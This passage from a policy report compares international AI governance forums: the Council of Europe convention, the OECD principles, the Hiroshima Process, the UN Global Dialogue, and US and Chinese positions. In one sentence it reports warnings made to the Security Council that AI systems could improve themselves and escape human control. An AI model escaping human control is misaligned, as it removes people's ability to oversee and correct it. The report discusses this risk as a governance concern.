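The convention's duties are not yet binding because it has not entered into force. Five signatories must ratify it first, including at least three Council of Europe members. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member of the Council of Europe. After the fifth ratification, at least three more months must pass before the convention enters into force. Even if four more signatories had ratified on 24 October, the earliest possible date would have been 1 February 2027.

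Ten countries outside Europe took part in negotiating the convention: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have signed it, but none of them has ratified it. Their signatures, including the American one from 2024, signal support but do not bind them to carry out the convention's duties.

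### The same risk under all four

Suppose a company builds a system on an advanced language model to check applications for welfare benefits. The company finds in testing that the system wrongly flags people with foreign names as likely fraudsters. A public welfare agency wants to use the system anyway. The table assumes that the agency's country supports all four arrangements and that the convention is in force.

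| | The government | The developer | If they disclose nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | Should promote transparency through its policies | Should explain the system's limitations and help people to challenge its results | No penalty |
| Hiroshima Process | Has no specific duty to disclose | Should publish the system's limitations under the code; may describe its testing in a public report | No penalty; the OECD does not look for missing facts |
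| Council of Europe convention | Must ensure that the risk is documented and that applicants can contest decisions and complain | Must do what national law or its contract with the agency requires | National authorities may act; other parties may raise the matter |
| Dialogue | May mention the case in a statement | May mention it in a written contribution | No consequence |

Only the convention would oblige a government to help a rejected applicant. The Hiroshima questionnaire might not reveal the fault, because a company could describe its testing methods accurately without mentioning the results.

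The result under the convention also depends on who uses the system. If a private bank used it to check loan applications, the convention's principles would cover a customer in Norway, while one in Ukraine might have to rely on a voluntary industry code. If an intelligence service used it to protect national security, the government would not have to apply the convention. If the company were still developing the system, the research exemption would probably apply.

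### What countries outside the G7 and the OECD can influence

Senegal belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD. As a member of GPAI, it can take part in discussions about the OECD's future work on AI, including how to improve the Hiroshima reporting scheme. The OECD is also preparing a policy toolkit with countries that are not GPAI members. These are opportunities to influence how governments apply the principles, but Senegal has no seat in the OECD Council, which adopts and revises the principles. Joining the Friends Group would not give it a vote on the G7's code either.

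The convention is harder to join. Senegal cannot sign because it took no part in the negotiations. Once the convention is in force, the Council of Europe may invite other countries to join, but only if every existing party agrees. A country that joined would have considerable influence, since any party can propose amendments and takes part in the conference. It would also have to help pay for the conference's work.

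Uruguay is outside the G7 and the OECD too, but it has had more influence over the convention because it joined the negotiations, as did Argentina and Peru. No African country took part, and Israel and Japan were the only Asian countries from outside the Council that did. The Council had invited only interested countries that shared its values and aims.

At the Dialogue, Senegal has the same right to speak as France or the United States, and it can take part in the consultations on common understandings before the New York session. Abhishek Singh, an Indian official, argued on the 2025 panel that countries of the Global South need a place in the forums where decisions are made, because a few companies in a few countries hold most of the power over AI. The Dialogue gives them a place, but governments have so far made few decisions there.

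Any country can also copy the OECD's definition or the convention's duties into its own law without permission. Its citizens could then benefit from rules that others spent years negotiating, but its government would have no vote when the OECD or the convention's parties revised the originals.

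## Does the Dialogue duplicate the other forums, or add something they lack?

Critics who say the Dialogue duplicates other forums may mean that it has the same members, covers the same subjects, produces the same documents, or uses diplomats and money that the others also need. Its subjects overlap heavily with theirs, and it competes with them for people's time. But no forum outside the UN has the same membership, and none produces anything like the co-chairs' summary, the Dialogue's only document so far.

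### Members, subjects, documents and resources

In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven major AI agreements made outside the UN. The G7 countries belonged to all seven, and 118 countries belonged to none. In *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN’s blueprint*, Kerry (2024) took these figures from a leaked draft and thought they exaggerated how excluded other countries were. The G7 invites African leaders to its summits, and countries such as Brazil, Kenya and Rwanda took part in at least one of the other groups. All UN members had also helped to adopt ethics recommendations at UNESCO. But guests at a G7 summit have no vote on the G7's code. The European Union's delegate said in Geneva that the UN's whole membership had never before had a meeting devoted to AI governance (*Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026).

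Other forums already work on most of the Dialogue's seven subjects. In its submission to the organisers, the OECD (2026) listed its definition of an AI system, its framework for reporting AI incidents, a catalogue of more than 1,000 tools for trustworthy AI and a database of over 2,200 policies. It wanted the Dialogue to bring this work to a wider audience and avoid duplicating it. The OECD has an interest in that arrangement, because its members would keep writing the definitions and the UN would help spread them.

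Capacity-building is a partial exception. In the consultations before Geneva, governments, unlike most other groups, ranked it above safety. If the Dialogue concentrated on frontier safety, it would therefore repeat much of what the summits and testing institutes do and neglect what governments asked for.

On capacity-building, the greater risk is that the Dialogue will duplicate the UN's own work, which already includes hundreds of AI projects. On 2 July, four days before the Dialogue opened, ITU helped launch another body, the AI for Good Global Commission. According to Tanner and colleagues, it brings together about 44 political leaders, UN officials and technology executives, and its priority is to help the 2.2 billion people still offline. Guy Ryder, the UN's Under-Secretary-General for Policy, acknowledged in Geneva that the UN had to make its own AI work more coherent.

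The ranking does not mean that governments ignore safety. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, told delegates that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable systems but are exposed to their risks. Training experts in those countries would serve both priorities.

The documents overlap least, because the Geneva summary only records a debate. This could change if future summaries included collections of good practices and examples of successful AI use, as CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, suggested. The OECD's catalogue already collects tools and examples of their use, so following this suggestion could duplicate the OECD's work, which CCIA also warned against.

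For small governments, the time and money needed to attend may matter more than any formal overlap between the forums. Within about six weeks in the summer of 2026, the G7 met in France, the UN held the Dialogue and two other digital meetings in Geneva, and China hosted its AI conference in Shanghai. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) recommended holding the Dialogue alongside existing events, which saves some trips.

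Travelling to even one meeting can be expensive. Linda Bonyo, who runs the African organisation Lawyers Hub, told the closing session that the average African participant had spent €2,500 to reach Geneva, while some other participants had spent only €200. She gave no source for these figures. She also said that visa refusals had kept people away. On the UN's own costs, Chatham House reported that the secretariat would apparently depend on voluntary contributions, including from technology companies, which would then be helping to fund a forum that discusses how to govern them.

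### Legitimacy from taking part and legitimacy from results

An institution can be legitimate because the people it affects have a say in it, or because it gets good results. The Dialogue is stronger on the first count because it is open to every country, whereas the network of AI safety institutes has only ten members but produces useful tests, and the Dialogue has few results so far.

The UN's defenders point mainly to participation. Ryder said that the UN's great advantage was "the legitimacy of its universality". The co-chairs' summary, as quoted by the Center on International Cooperation, calls the UN a "distinctive platform". The UN's membership supports this claim, but on the second afternoon of the meeting the co-chairs ran out of time and apologised to the delegations still waiting to speak. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued that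 including states was not enough, and that people affected by AI also needed a way to contribute to decisions.

Oweke explains why many developing countries want a say in AI governance before there are any results to judge. They consider the OECD's deal on taxing multinational companies unfair and are now pursuing a UN tax convention to correct it. Because rules that others have settled are hard to change, they want to take part before the rules for AI are set.

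The OECD's definition of an AI system supports this comparison, since it has spread even though most UN members had no part in writing it. But the tax talks are meant to produce a convention, and the Dialogue has no mandate to negotiate one. Oweke points out that governments could change this at the review of the Global Digital Compact by adding a negotiated outcome or starting talks on a legal instrument.

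Even Oweke attributes part of the Dialogue's legitimacy to the possibility of concrete outcomes, not only to participation. PNAI (2026), a policy network within the UN's Internet Governance Forum, similarly proposed judging global discussions by whether they lead to coordinated action. The Dialogue has not yet led to such action.

### The case against another forum

In 2024 Kerry argued that AI governance was already plentiful, as the Council of Europe had identified about 450 initiatives. Kerry also argued that small groups of like-minded countries could agree faster than 193 governments with very different interests, and that having many centres of activity let work continue in one if another failed. Kerry thought the UN should concentrate on giving more countries access to AI and the skills to use it.

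The G7 moved faster than the UN. It issued its code five months after launching the Hiroshima Process. The UN took eleven months to go from promising to create the Dialogue to adopting the resolution that set its rules, and the Dialogue first met ten months after that.

However, Kerry was criticising a plan for a larger UN role, which included a body to evaluate technical standards. The General Assembly created something much weaker. Some of the progress Kerry credited to smaller groups has also proved fragile. The EU has since postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. Kerry also cited the Biden administration's AI policy, but its successor rejects global governance of AI.

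Duplicate forums waste officials' time, but businesses have a different complaint about fragmented laws. Conflicting national laws can force a company to change its product for each country, which CCIA says is especially hard on small firms. The *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) also asks governments to avoid fragmentation. Some developing countries agree. Rwanda's technology minister, Paula Ingabire, said in Geneva that African entrepreneurs struggle to expand when every market has different rules.

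A forum open to every country could help if governments used it to agree on shared terms and compatible rules. But CCIA does not want it to seek binding frameworks or negotiated outcomes, and would rely on voluntary standards from technical bodies such as ISO. Under that approach, governments could still adopt conflicting laws.

Better organisation cannot remove the problem Joris de Mooij raised in his warning for the Center on International Cooperation about the lowest common denominator. Governments took very different positions in Geneva. Austria called for a binding global framework, saying voluntary guidelines were not enough. Indonesia summed up its position as "capacity before compliance", and the United States favoured voluntary cooperation with industry. A common understanding that all three accepted could support training and information-sharing, but it would probably include little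 about what companies must do.

### The United States and China

The United States let the General Assembly adopt resolution 79/325 without a vote in August 2025. A month later, at a Security Council debate the day before the Dialogue's launch, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the United States was the only country to object, and it stayed away from the launch. CSIS explains that the administration believes international governance slows innovation and is open to Chinese influence, and that it prefers to spread American standards by exporting American technology.

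In New Delhi in February 2026, Michael Kratsios repeated that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He also named the Dialogue, months before its first session, as one of the forums that "maintain a general atmosphere of fear".

American officials then became somewhat more open to talks. In June, the State Department official Jacob Helberg saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries on some issues, though the administration still opposed global frameworks, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). In Geneva, the White House adviser Katie Strickland promoted AI adoption and said that only voluntary cooperation between government and industry was agile enough to keep AI secure. The machine-generated United Nations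 transcript contains no attack on the Dialogue or on global governance, but Strickland ran out of time before finishing.

On 23 September 2026, France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold a ministerial meeting on frontier AI. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that the subject falls within the Council's responsibility for international security because AI makes dangerous biological, chemical and cyber expertise easier to obtain. Unlike the Dialogue, the Council can bind states, but it has only 15 members, and the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

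Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Council. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves and escape human control. Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

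Governments were less united. The French foreign minister urged countries to write common rules within the UN, Shang and Tan (2026) reported for Xinhua in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls. Kratsios said that rapid progress at the frontier of AI was no reason to pause, and warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

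That warning allows for talks but not for common global rules, so the American position has softened less than Strickland's speech suggested. This is also a problem for the co-chairs of the New York session, who must turn discussion into common understandings. The United States could accept a modest text on training or incidents, as it accepted the New Delhi Declaration, but it would be much more likely to oppose anything that looked like a first step towards a regulator.

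China takes the opposite view of the UN's role. Its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, called the UN the "main channel" for AI governance and said that countries should be able to choose AI products without taking sides. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026) also reports a strong emphasis on capacity-building. This matches what many developing countries want, but CSIS points out that it also serves China, because standards agreed by many governments would dilute American influence. China is a powerful backer for the Dialogue, but its support may also make the United States more suspicious of it.

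### The Dialogue of Dialogues

The organisers respond to the charge of duplication by saying that the Dialogue should connect other forums. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* described this aim before the first session, and López repeated it at the end. Two sessions on the second afternoon were devoted to it.

The first was a panel on existing AI governance initiatives. One speaker wanted the same methods for evaluating AI everywhere, but different rules for its use in different countries and industries. Another recommended learning from two decades of internet governance, in which the UN had allowed useful work to develop outside its own system. The same speaker proposed international human rights law as the common framework.

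The second session was the "Dialogue of Dialogues". Iceland's president, Halla Tómasdóttir, said that most sets of AI principles point in the same direction, but that countries have not agreed on common standards or practical accountability. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted that countries would make different choices but warned against a patchwork of rules that nobody could navigate. Namibia's technology minister, Emma Theofelus, wanted a flexible framework by May 2027 that small states could adapt for their own laws. Ryder expected the G7, the G20 and the summits to continue and suggested that the UN could be a reference point for them.

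Nobody spoke for the OECD, the G7, the Council of Europe or the network of AI safety institutes in that session. The OECD had told the organisers that involving organisations from outside the UN was essential. Participants could agree that the forums should be better connected, but they could not work out how to connect them with the people who run them.

Costa Rica made the most practical proposal, a "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). Its technology minister, Paula Bogantes, reported from the discussion on safety that countries did not need identical rules, but did need common definitions, shared technical standards and clearer ways to show that an AI system complies with the law. Chatham House suggests five parts for such a minimum. Groups outside the UN have already done some work on each of them:

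| Part | Existing work | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terms | A definition of an AI system | OECD |
| Comparable risk categories | A framework for classifying AI systems by their possible effects | OECD |
| Consistent documentation | The Hiroshima Process reporting form | G7 and OECD |
| Compatible incident reports | A definition of an AI incident and a common reporting framework | OECD |
| Tests in several languages | A joint test of AI agents in nine languages | Network of AI safety institutes |

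Most UN members do not belong to any of these groups. If the Dialogue drafted its own version of each item, it would duplicate years of work. It would add more by letting countries outside the groups examine the existing versions, ask for changes and decide whether to use them. The definition of an AI incident that Bengio requested at the Security Council is a good candidate for this review, since the OECD has one but there is no worldwide agreement to use it.

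Another proposal in Geneva was to organise the Scientific Panel's seven working groups so that their findings fed directly into the Dialogue's four themes. The Dialogue's organisers and the Panel could do this without waiting for the OECD or the G7.

Chatham House expects the approach to work best among countries outside the rivalry between the United States and China, because it cannot bind either of them. It also warns that poor coordination could fragment AI governance further. Its comparison with the World Health Organization and the UN's civil aviation agency is too generous, since both have permanent staff and can adopt international rules. The Dialogue of Dialogues is the name of a conference session, and resolution 79/325 does not mention it. One participant in the July discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues compared the UN's most plausible role to conducting an orchestra,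 but the OECD, the G7 and the summit hosts do not have to follow the UN's lead.

### Rival groupings and a bilateral deal

China and the United States are also building their own groups. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. Participants in the July discussion noted that no Western countries and few African ones had signed, and saw the organisation as more display than clear commitment. It also fits poorly with China's description of the UN as the main channel, though it could become a way to deliver training and technology.

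The US-led Pax Silica, launched in December 2025, deals mainly with supply chains for computer chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories after its second summit in June 2026. It overlaps little with the Dialogue in subject, but governments may value it more than a seat at a UN meeting, because many signatories hope that joining will protect their access to American AI models. Several participants in the discussion questioned what it could deliver without a public plan.

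Governments can join these groups and still take part in the UN's work. El Salvador and Costa Rica both joined Pax Silica at the June summit, less than two weeks before the Geneva meeting. El Salvador's ambassador co-chaired the first Dialogue, and Costa Rica proposed the minimum for interoperability. Still, some participants feared that the American and Chinese groups would divide AI governance into two camps.

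The United States and China can also deal with each other directly. In September 2026 they reached a narrow arrangement on AI incidents. The Center on International Cooperation distinguishes this arrangement from the coalitions of like-minded states and from the UN's universal processes. Participants in the July discussion had doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much that autumn unless the two countries first cooperated on such specific problems. The arrangement is a start, but it covers only two governments. If an AI agent built in either country broke into a hospital's computers in Kenya, the Kenyan government would still need its own way to get information from the developer.
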